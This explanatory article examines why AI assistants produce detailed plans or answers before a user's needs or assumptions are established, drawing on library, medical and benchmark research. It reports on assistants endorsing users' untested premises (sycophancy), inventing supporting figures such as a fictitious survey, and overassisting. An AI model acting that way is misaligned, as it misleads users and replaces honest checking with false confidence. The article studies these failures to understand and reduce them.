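# Why AI Assistants Offer Detailed Solutions Before the Problem Is Established

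## What does it mean to solve a problem before it is established?

Language-model assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that reply to requests in ordinary language. When asked for a strategy, design or diagnosis, they often write a complete one before anyone has checked what the user needs, whether the request rests on something true, or whether anybody wants it. The result is a *premature solution*, a complete answer, plan or design that comes before anyone has established the facts or goals it depends on. Doctors, librarians and technical-support volunteers were familiar with this error in people long before the assistants existed.

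Suppose a user asks an assistant for a launch plan for a dog-walking app. The assistant sets a 15% commission on each walk and a £9 monthly subscription, lays out a nine-month roadmap that starts with GPS tracking, and adds a six-week marketing calendar that ends with a puppy-photo contest. A competent consultant might give much the same plan to a client with a proven service, but here nobody has asked whether dog owners want the app.

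### What may be missing

The plan could lack details of a goal the user has already settled on, or rest on a belief that nobody has tested. Or the user may not have formed a goal yet. The reply looks the same in all three cases, which is probably why people treat them as one problem, but the remedies differ.

Suppose the user already runs a dog-walking business, with six employed walkers and two hundred regular clients who book by text message. She knows she wants to stop answering texts at midnight. Her message was an *underspecified request*, meaning it left out information that the assistant needed to choose between materially different answers. A commission on each walk makes no sense for walkers on her own payroll. The assistant could have avoided this mistake with one *clarifying question*, meaning a question whose answer could change the solution, such as "Is the app for your own walkers,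 or a marketplace for anyone's?" She could have answered it in a few seconds.

Suppose a different user answers every clarifying question promptly. They want a dog-walking marketplace in Leeds, have £20,000 to spend and plan to launch in spring. The plan may still be worthless, because it depends on the belief that owners will book strangers through an app. That belief is a *core assumption*, meaning that if it is false, the whole solution fails. Here it concerns *demand*, the willingness of people to use or pay for the product. If the assistant asks whether dog owners want the app, the user will mostly repeat the belief that prompted the request. Asking "Who has tried to book a walk with you so far?" is more useful because the answer can show whether anyone has looked for evidence. But the evidence itself has to come from outside the conversation, such as from talking to owners or taking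 bookings by hand for a month.

Untested demand also differs from a *false premise*, which is something untrue that a request takes for granted. If the user had written that Leeds has no other dog-walking services, an assistant could correct that from general knowledge or a quick search. But it could not establish from either source that two hundred particular households would pay for this app.

The remaining case is harder to see from the outside. A third user is tired of office work, likes dogs and has read about people who sell apps, but hasn't decided whether to aim for a company, a side income or afternoons outdoors. A clarifying question about revenue targets would assume that decision had been made, and the user would probably make up a number to be polite. It would be more useful to help the user think the choice through, for example by discussing what an ordinary week would look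 like under each option or what prompted the idea. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "premature execution" for cases where an assistant carries out a request before the user has worked out the goal behind it.

Real requests mix these cases. The woman in Leeds, for example, may be wrong that her clients would give up texting. The distinction matters mainly for reading the research, because most of the evidence concerns missing details. Those are easier to test than untested demand, since a tester can delete a detail from a complete request and see whether a model asks for it.

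### Sycophancy, hallucination and verbosity

Three better-known faults of language models often appear in the same reply as a premature solution and are easily confused with it.

The nearest term is *sycophancy*, which in everyday use means telling users what they want to hear. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition. A response is sycophantic only if the user expresses or implies a belief, preference or self-image, the response moves towards it, and this makes the response less truthful, for example by omitting scrutiny of the premise or a correction that the user needed. Besides flattery, this covers "premise endorsement", in which a model accepts a flawed assumption and builds on it, even if the response simply proceeds as if the premise were true.

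By that standard, the dog-walking plan is arguably sycophantic even though it contains no praise, because it accepts the assumption in the user's request that the app is worth launching. It is debatable how much the plan degrades the user's judgement, and Li and colleagues have so far tried their rule only in a pilot on 48 items. Premature solutions and sycophancy overlap only where the assistant accepts a user's core assumptions. If it guesses at a commission for a woman who employs her walkers, the guess is wrong but doesn't agree with any belief of hers. Sycophancy can also occur without a premature solution, as when a user who has run the trial and has the takings to show for it asks for an opinion on a clumsy pricing page, and the assistant calls the page superb.

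*Hallucination* is the invention of facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes it as producing plausible but incorrect statements under uncertainty, and compares it to a student guessing on a hard exam. If the launch plan cites a survey in which 64% of Leeds dog owners asked for such an app, and no such survey exists, the assistant has hallucinated. This is especially harmful because the invented survey takes the place of the missing check. But the plan would be just as premature if the survey were deleted and every price corrected. An assistant can also hallucinate when the question has nothing missing from it, for example by giving the wrong year for a battle.

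*Verbosity* is length beyond what the request needed. To measure it, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each of 304 prompts and counted how many characters longer a model's reply was. Most of the prompts ask for a simple fact or a single line of code, and the extra length is padding. Another 60 are noise, pleasantries or vague openers such as "help" and "fix this", for which the ideal reply is a brief acknowledgement or a short question. Borisov and colleagues call long replies to these prompts "vacuum-filling", and this is where verbosity overlaps with premature solutions. Length alone is a poor guide to whether a solution is premature, however, since "Charge £15 a walk, start in May, put flyers in parks" is only eleven words long and has every defect of the nine-month roadmap.

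In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to group several of these faults under miscalibration, which they define as a mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. A hallucinating model is too confident in its facts, a model that assumes context the user never supplied is too confident in its reading of the request, and a sycophantic model puts too much weight on the user being right. They offer miscalibration as a way to diagnose failures and do not claim that it is the only root cause. It fits missing details well but untested demand less well, because a model could correctly estimate a one-in-five chance that anyone wants the app and still write the launch plan since the user asked for one.

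### How people guard against the same error

Librarians have the oldest formal safeguard against answering before the problem is established. Goldin (2026) recounts in *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer* that the librarian Samuel Swett Green told the founding conference of the American Library Association in 1876 that readers needed conversation as well as catalogues. That idea grew into the *reference interview*, in which the librarian questions the reader before searching for anything.

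The classic account of why this works is Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (1967), which draws on long recorded interviews with librarians at companies and research organisations. It describes four levels of a question. The question begins as a vague dissatisfaction that the person cannot put into words (the visceral need), becomes a rambling mental description (the conscious need), then a clear statement (the formalized need), and finally the version the person presents, trimmed to what the system seems able to deliver (the compromised need). The librarian's skill is working backwards from the compromised need. Taylor's informants described a request for an address in a directory that grew into a search on moulds, and a check on a place name that turned into a question about rat repellents. "Write me a launch plan" also looks like a compromised need, because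 people know assistants can produce plans.

Taylor thought the purpose behind a request was probably the most critical thing for a librarian to learn, because people often cannot define what they want but can explain why they want it. This suggests that asking "What will you use this for?" will often be more useful than a list of questions about format and budget. Taylor's report bases this on the testimony of a small group of specialists with highly motivated clients, and Taylor acknowledged that no quantitative data existed. In 1986 Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney published a method of asking about the person's situation and intended use. Dewdney's field research, as Goldin reports it, found that users got more helpful answers from librarians trained in the method.

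Doctors use the term *premature closure* for committing to a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* describes it as the most common cognitive mistake physicians make. The paper also cites an analysis of 100 diagnostic errors by Graber and colleagues, which found that faulty thinking contributed to about three quarters of them.

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, looked for premature closure by giving 58 medical students twelve written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading detail. In one, a patient with cirrhosis of the liver had a history of prostate cancer. When the detail came at the start, average accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students spent less time on each word of the case (0.44 seconds against 0.49).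 When it came at the end, accuracy fell less, to 0.17, and reading time did not change significantly. The students who met the wrong idea early therefore seem to have read the case less carefully. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that misleading information can lead to a wrong diagnosis through premature closure, and that their experiment observed this directly. They also concede that shorter reading time alone is not definitive evidence of premature closure, since the students may have read on to confirm their first idea. The researchers had also told the students to hurry and that first impressions are often correct.

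Researchers have since applied the term "premature closure" to language models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines it as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty" and found it in all five models tested. In one example, a patient mentions recurrent hand tremors with almost no context, and Grok 3 responds with a detailed list of possible diagnoses and interim advice.

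*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a clearer case. At each step, the model Kimi K2 Thinking could either request one item of information or give its solution. It immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia and missed an acute leukaemia that a blood count would have revealed. The evaluator judged the treatment plan for sepsis clinically appropriate. As with the dog-walking plan, the work was sound but rested on an assumption nobody had checked, and the patient could not have supplied the missing fact because finding it required a test.

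Programmers call a related mistake the *XY problem*, which the reference page xyproblem.info defines as asking about an attempted solution (Y) and leaving out the actual problem (X). In the standard example, someone on a technical forum asks how to print the last three characters of a filename. A helper supplies the Unix shell command, `${foo: -3}`, then asks why the person needs three characters and whether they want the file's extension. The person says yes. Extensions vary in length, so the helper offers a different command, `${foo##*.}`, which removes everything up to and including the last dot.

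| Filename | Last three characters | Everything after the last dot |
|---|---|---|
| report.pdf | pdf | pdf |
| photo.jpeg | peg | jpeg |
| script.py | .py | py |
| README | DME | README |

The literal answer was correct and works on the first file, so a quick test can miss this sort of mistake. The request also wrongly assumed that every extension has three letters. (The better command fails too on README, which has no extension.) The helper in this story answered before asking a question, but this did little harm because the answer was only one line long. A launch plan or a system design gives the user far more to read, and to become attached to, before the helper asks.

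Forums and libraries disagree about who should prevent this. The advice on xyproblem.info is mainly for the person asking, who should describe the broader picture along with any attempted fix. In a library reference interview, the person answering is responsible. Taylor's findings support the librarians' approach, at least for newcomers, because someone whose need is still half-formed cannot be more explicit about it.

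### How developers make an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. In *pre-training*, a neural network learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large amount of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer requests. Given the dog-walking request, it might write a second request, as if both came from a list. *Instruction tuning* then trains the model on example requests paired with good responses, so that it starts to reply like an assistant.

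In *preference training*, which comes next, human or automated raters compare alternative responses to the same request, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. One common method trains a separate "reward model" to predict the raters' choices, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the assistant's score. Another, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant directly on those choices. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code. In the simplest form of preference training, each alternative is a single reply. For the dog-walking request, raters might have to choose between a full plan and a two-line question without knowing whether any owner ever booked a walk.

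## How early do assistants commit to an answer, and what does it cost?

To test when an assistant commits to an answer, researchers need a conversation that reveals the facts gradually and a task that can be marked right or wrong. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took ordinary test problems with known answers, split the instructions into pieces and had a program supply them one at a time. Many of the numbers on premature answers come from this experiment or from reruns of it. According to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page, which provides the code, the paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

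### A problem in five pieces

Laban and colleagues split one of the problems into five pieces. The user first asks how long it will be before a boy called Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds that he is up against his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and, finally, that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

Before the last piece arrives, the answer appears to be 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. But melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, so the pile grows by only 12 an hour and Jay needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours. An assistant that worked the problem out afresh would have little trouble with this. Suppose, though, that it has already answered "3 hours" and tries to repair that answer. In 3 hours 24 snowballs melt, and replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, which makes 4.2. This looks like a careful revision and is wrong, because the snowballs keep melting during the extra 1.2 hours. (Repeat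 the repair for ever and the total does creep up to 5.)

A *simulated user*, a program that plays the person in the conversation, has the whole problem and reveals at most one piece per turn. Nobody tells the assistant that more information is coming. The simulated user is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, so it can pick the piece that best fits the assistant's last reply. If the assistant asks how fast Jay works, the next piece should be his speed. Another program sorts each reply into one of seven types, such as a clarification, a discussion of the problem or an *answer attempt*, which is an explicit and complete solution. It then extracts and grades every attempt. The conversation ends when an attempt is right or the pieces run out.

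Only the best attempt counts, so an assistant gets up to five tries at the snowball problem when it comes in pieces and one try when it comes whole. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out this advantage in the conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, and it makes the losses they found harder to dismiss.

The experiment used about 600 instructions from six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. It tested fifteen models, from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was then among the best available. Each model ran on each instruction ten times under each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations that cost about $5,000.

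### What the pieces cost

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. Scores were on average 39% lower than with the whole instruction. The size of the drop varied by task, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores out of 100 illustrate.

| Task | Whole instruction at once | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
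| Commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School maths | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The middle column is a control for information lost when the instructions were cut up and reworded. Any such loss would lower the scores there too, but averaged over all the models, they were still 95.1% of the scores with the original instructions. Laban and colleagues had already discarded any instruction that lost more than a fifth of its score in this condition in trial runs, so a high figure was partly assured. Still, the same pieces produced far worse answers when they arrived over several turns.

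Not every task suffers. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document to translate, two more sentences at a time, the scores did not fall. A new sentence leaves the translation of the earlier ones intact, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole calculation. The launch plan is more like the snowball problem, because learning that the walkers are employees changes the pricing, the features and the marketing.

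A 39% loss could mean that the models can no longer solve some of the problems, or that they solve the same problems less dependably. To separate these, Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each problem. They define *aptitude* as the score at the 90th percentile, roughly what the model achieves on a good run, and *unreliability* as the distance from there down to the 10th percentile:

aptitude = P90, unreliability = P90 − P10

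Aptitude fell by 16% on average. Unreliability rose by 112%, leaving good and bad runs of the same problem about 50 points apart. Aptitude is a lenient measure, however. On tasks scored as right or wrong, about two successes in ten runs are enough for a perfect aptitude score, but a user normally gets one run.

Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, did not solve this. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it had the whole instruction, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when the instruction came in pieces, presumably because one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, but they lost about as much as the other models.

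Splitting an instruction into two pieces was also enough to cause the problem. Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into progressively more pieces, and GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs grew from 19 points with the whole instruction to 49 points with two pieces. They acknowledge in the 2026 version that they chose unusually complex instructions for this test, so splitting may affect simpler requests less.

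### When the first answer comes

In four of the six tasks, the models mostly attempted a full answer on the first turn, when they had seen only the opening piece. Two of these tasks, captions and summaries, call for a draft at every turn, so answering at once was not a mistake. Database queries and software commands are better evidence of answering too early, because an assistant could have asked a question first.

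The timing of the first answer attempt varied enough to compare early answers with late ones only in the Python and maths conversations. Laban and colleagues grouped these conversations by how far along they were when the first attempt came, and averaged the final scores for each group.

| First answer attempt | All 15 models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 | 36.0 | 39.5 |
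| Second fifth | 40.5 | 41.4 | 43.1 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 | 56.2 | 53.5 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 | 90.4 | 50.2 |

Laban and colleagues conclude that premature attempts lower performance, probably because the model fills the gaps with assumptions that later conflict with what the user reveals. This is plausible, but the table shows a correlation within simulated conversations. The study did not assign conversations to early or late answers, and problems whose opening piece leads a model to guess may be harder anyway. DeepSeek-R1 also doesn't fit the pattern, since it did worse when it waited until the last fifth of the conversation than when it answered in the third or fourth.

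The stopping rule may also bias the table. A conversation ends at the first correct answer, so success makes it shorter. Suppose a problem comes in five pieces and the assistant first answers, wrongly, on turn 2. If it never gets the answer right, the conversation runs to five turns and the first attempt came 40% of the way through. If it succeeds on turn 3, the conversation stops there and the first attempt came 67% of the way through. If the fifths are fractions of the turns that actually took place, as the paper's wording suggests, successful conversations will tend to fall in the lower rows of the table whether or not waiting helped. This seems unlikely to explain a doubling of the score, but it could explain some of it.

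### Why a wrong start is hard to undo

Early guesses do harm mainly when the model keeps them after a new fact contradicts them, and the length of the answers suggests that models often do. In the code, database and summary tasks, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to the whole instruction, and each later attempt was longer than the one before. Final attempts were 20% to 300% longer than their single-message equivalents. Even the programs that worked were longer, averaging 850 characters against 668. Laban and colleagues call this "answer bloat" and attribute it to models building on their old attempts without removing the assumptions in them.

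Assistants also tend to overlook facts from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, where new documents arrive at each turn, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary pointed to documents from the latest turn, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third.

Reminders would fix the problem if forgetting were its only cause. Laban and colleagues tested two kinds of reminder on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. In the first, the user repeats every earlier piece of information at each turn. In the second, the conversation runs as usual, and the user then lists all the pieces in a final message.

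| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then a final recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Whole instruction at once | 93.0 | 86.8 |

The final recap helps more, but it is unrealistic because nobody in a real conversation knows which message will be the last. According to the 2026 version, the recap message also included a statement that the model's earlier answers were wrong. Even with that hint, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than it did when given the same list of pieces in a fresh conversation. It had all the facts both times, and the difference was the earlier conversation, which is why Laban and colleagues advise users to ask for a summary of everything they have said so far and take it to a new chat.

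In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant's own earlier replies make its final answer worse. They took finished piecemeal conversations, replaced all the assistant's replies except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 over 2,973 conversations. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies barely changed the result, so any benefit did not come from shortening the conversation.

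Li and colleagues then changed one reply at a time in 237 conversations, chosen because the model had done clearly better with the whole instruction. Here the effect was much larger. In the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, 48.4% of the failed conversations contained at least one reply whose removal turned failure into success. That figure makes the edits look more effective than they were, because each conversation offered about six replies to try and a single success was enough. Most individual edits changed nothing. Rerunning a conversation can also fix it by luck, but in a check with one model, Qwen3-14B, editing a reply helped more than a plain rerun did.

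This supports Laban and colleagues' explanation for some conversations, but reliance on old answers probably doesn't account for most of a 39% loss, since deleting those answers recovers so little on average. Deletion can also do harm, though, by removing the question that a user's "yes" answered. My best reading of the two experiments is that a few bad replies do a lot of harm, and that scattering the facts over several messages does some harm by itself.

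### Newer models, and a less passive user

Laban's team has since repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported the results in February 2026. The average loss was 33%, down from 39% for the original fifteen models. Performance on Python improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. The real improvement may be a little smaller, because according to The Decoder the new loss was measured against the score with all the pieces in a single message, while the original was measured against the slightly higher score for the uncut instruction.

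The September 2026 rerun by Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and three older models. How far scores dropped when instructions were split into pieces depended on the model and the task, and a high score on whole instructions did not predict a small drop. In roughly a third of cases (977 of 2,989), the model did clearly worse with split instructions. Newer models have come out since, so even these results may overstate the problem for someone using today's best assistant.

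Other groups have applied the method in new settings. *SCB* (2026) tested voice assistants, and all four commercial systems scored lower when a spoken problem came in pieces than when all the pieces came at once. The loss ranged from 5 points for GPT-4o Realtime to 25.3 for a smaller version of the same model. A fifth system, LEGO, scored 77.5% either way. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), where the assistant searches documents to answer questions, 44.2% of its turns were answer attempts and 40.7% were requests for clarification. Evidently, how often assistants answer on the first turn varies, and some kinds of question prompt far more requests for clarification than others.

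Models that hold back at first can still commit to a wrong answer later. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical questions and presented the possible answers over several turns. Accuracy and the ability to keep rejecting wrong suggestions fell by up to 30% on average. Models that had rightly declined to choose often switched to the next suggestion, at almost the same rate whether it was correct or not.

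In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that Laban and colleagues are wrong to blame the model. They see a provisional answer as a rational response to an incomplete request, since training rewards helpfulness and tends to penalise evasive replies. The problem starts when the simulated user doesn't object to the answer "3 hours" and just mentions that snowballs melt. The model can easily take this as another detail about a plan the user has accepted, when a real user might have said "no, that's too short". Liu and colleagues put a second model between the user and the assistant to rewrite the user's scattered remarks as one complete instruction, and report that this recovers much of the lost performance.

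They are right about the passive user, and it is a serious limitation. They also claim, more strongly, that bigger models and better training cannot close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to work out what the user means. That is true on the first turn, but by the last turn of Laban and colleagues' test, the conversation contains every fact. There is also evidence that training can help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models on the models' own single-message answers, which brought them to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance.

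It is unclear whether a more realistic user would make the measured loss smaller or larger. A user who objects to wrong guesses would presumably make it smaller. Laban suspects that real losses are larger, because people change their minds halfway through and the simulated user never does. Laban and colleagues call the experiment a "stress test" and do not offer it as a measurement of natural conversation.

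The simulated user also has an exact goal and every fact the assistant needs. It resembles the dog-walking business owner who forgot to mention her six employees, not the founder who has never checked whether anyone in Leeds would book a stranger. So these results can't be used to estimate how often assistants plan for untested demand or how much harm that does.

### Would a person have waited?

People jump to conclusions too, like the medical students who read a case less carefully after an early false lead. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in a teaching task. A small language model played a student and worked through a puzzle in writing. The teacher saw this reasoning 50 characters at a time, and after each addition could either wait or send a message, but could send only one. Waiting carried no penalty and gave the teacher more evidence,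 so the task is a fairly pure test of willingness to wait.

When a student worked through 30 brain teasers, 25 people recruited online stepped in 74% of the time, on average about three quarters of the way through the student's reasoning (0.74). The models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, stepped in 94% of the time, on average about a quarter of the way through (0.24). The student got 24 of the 30 puzzles wrong when left alone, so it was reasonable to step in often, but stepping in before the student had made any progress is harder to defend.

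The models also revealed more of the solution. Of their messages, 14.2% contained the full solution and another 45.1% came close, compared with 5.4% and 29.7% of people's messages. Some people told the student only that a line of thought was wrong or on the right track, which no model ever did.

Teo and colleagues ran a second condition in which the teacher saw the student's complete reasoning, and whether the final answer was right, before deciding whether to step in. Across 1,500 problems in maths, code and brain teasers, the models stepped in 54% of the time instead of 90%, and on fewer than 3% of the problems the student had solved. People stepped in about as often in both conditions. The models' messages turned a right answer into a wrong one in 1.2% of cases, compared with 5.4% when they had to decide as they went along. Part of that improvement must come from being told the result,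 which the models could not have learned by waiting. But they do seem able to tell when help is unnecessary once they have the facts, and they mostly don't seem to wait for them.

All the students were simulated, and the messages did not reliably help them with a similar problem afterwards. We don't know whether human learners would be better or worse off.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied *grounding*, the linguists' term for what two speakers do to make sure they understand each other, such as asking what the other meant. They used a model to label each turn in real conversations, drawn from ChatGPT and Bing Chat logs and from a collection in which a person played the assistant. They found that models were a third as likely as humans to initiate clarification.

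The humans in that comparison are the models' users, who clarified something in 6% of their turns, compared with 2% for the models. People who played the assistant also clarified something in 2% of their turns. This suggests that models don't ask less often than humans in the assistant role, although Shaikh and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because their tasks differed.

The models and the human assistants differed much more in how much they answered. The models supplied more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance that a user would have to correct the model or restate the request was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% once the user had just done so.

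Shaikh and colleagues also built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real opening requests, to see whether models ask a question when they should and otherwise answer. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% that random choice would give. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question, but on only about 2% of the rest.

The labels are somewhat doubtful, though. They come from a program that predicts, from the opening request alone, whether the user will go on to correct or clarify something. On ordinary conversations it scored 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5. Shaikh and colleagues made the labels more reliable by keeping only requests for which the prediction had come true. Some of these can't be answered as they stand, such as a fragment of code with no instruction. But another is "What causes tailbone pain?", and many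 people who type that would rather have a list of causes than a clarifying question.

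## Do models notice that something is missing?

A model that answers too early may have missed the gap in the request, or it may have registered the gap and answered anyway. The remedies differ. If models miss gaps, telling them to ask will produce questions in the wrong places, whereas if they register gaps, an instruction or a change in training might be enough. Researchers have found both faults, and the balance between them seems to depend on what is missing. ("Notice" here means only that something in a model's output or internal state separates requests with a gap from requests without one.)

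### Asking the model outright

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared how models judge a question with how they respond when asked to answer it. They used 1,000 short factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset. Annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. The other 425 had a single reading. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba answered every question and, in a separate run, judged whether it was ambiguous. Another model classified the responses by whether they contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

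When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models correctly identified between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer those same questions, seven of the ten answered more than 95% of them, and no model asked for clarification on more than 5%. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing" and suspect that training rewards direct answers.

The word "knowing" is doubtful, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called everything ambiguous would get every ambiguous question right without telling any two questions apart. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by giving the two kinds of question equal weight:

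balanced accuracy = (% of ambiguous questions called ambiguous + % of clear questions called clear) ÷ 2

A coin toss scores 50, and so does a model that always gives the same verdict. Su and Cardie's figures give the following results.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous (%) | Clear questions called clear (%) | Balanced accuracy | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification (%) |
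|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 62.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 61.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 58.6 | 59.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 38.1 | 59.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 50.8 | 55.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 94.1 | 54.6 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 38.4 | 53.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 39.5 | 52.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 36.7 | 52.4 | 0.3 |
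| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 31.8 | 50.8 | 1.9 |

The average is 56, so the models are poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4.1, one of the better judges, called about 654 of the 1,000 questions ambiguous and was right about 434 of them. A question it called ambiguous therefore had a 66% chance of being ambiguous, compared with 57.5% for the whole set. When ambiguous questions were rewritten to spell out one reading, the models still called 47% of them ambiguous on average.

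The test may partly explain the poor results. AmbigQA counts a question as clear if it has one reading given some accompanying Wikipedia passages, which the models did not see in this run. The judging prompt also defined ambiguity broadly. In addition, a model can only detect alternatives it has information about, a limit that *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) includes in its definition of ambiguity. For example, a model with no information about the 1999 *Annie* has one fewer reason to ask which film the user means.

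Even so, poor detection can't explain why GPT-4.1 called two thirds of the questions ambiguous but asked for clarification on only two of them. This evidence supports the "not showing" half of Su and Cardie's phrase better than the other half, although they say that in the answering run the model "is asked to answer it directly", which may have discouraged it from asking questions. It's also unclear whether users would have been better off if GPT-4.1 had acted on its judgements, since it would have asked for clarification on 52% of the clear questions.

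Models rarely asked for clarification, and when they did, the question was not always ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often of the ten models, did so for 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more selective, at 2.3% and 0.2%, but those percentages represent only about thirteen ambiguous questions and one clear one.

Su and Cardie also ran both tests with the Wikipedia passages included, as if the model had searched for the topic first. The share of correct answers rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. On ambiguous questions, Haiku's rate halved and Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable.

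But the models were slightly better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones when they had the passages. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 56 to 60, and Sonnet's rose from 62 to 67 even as it almost stopped asking clarifying questions. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a model can detect a gap without acting on it. It also suggests that an assistant that searches the web before replying may be less likely to ask what the user meant.

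### Gaps that leave no trace in the request

The newest model Su and Cardie tested was about a year old when their paper appeared in May 2026. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the more recent GPT-5.4, along with two smaller models built for "deep research", which means searching for sources and writing a long report with citations.

Wen and colleagues collected three junior researchers' queries over two weeks and compared the first wording of each query with the final one to see what people leave out. The first version lacked something in 176 cases. Of these, 45% lacked scope, such as a time, place or population, 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from three sets of test queries.

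With only the scope removed, GPT-5.4 gave no sign of noticing in 57% to 93% of its runs, depending on the test set, and asked the user about it in fewer than 2%. With every kind of detail removed, it gave no sign in 55% to 74% of runs and asked in 13% to 18%. The difficulty with scope is consistent with Su and Cardie's experiment. When models in that experiment correctly called a question ambiguous, they gave scope as the reason less often than people did, and too often answered instead that two things shared a name.

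One test query asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, one of the smaller models wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score for covering what the original question needed fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the experiment, citations supported the claims about as well as they did with the original queries, so checking the sources would not have revealed the problem.

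It is sometimes reasonable for a model not to mention missing information. For example, removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about an eczema drug did not lower the score. Wen and colleagues also classified only what the models wrote, so a model may have noticed a gap without mentioning it. But when models did show that they had noticed, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on, and in three of the four conditions these answers lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps a model notices may be the ones it is least able to fill by guessing.

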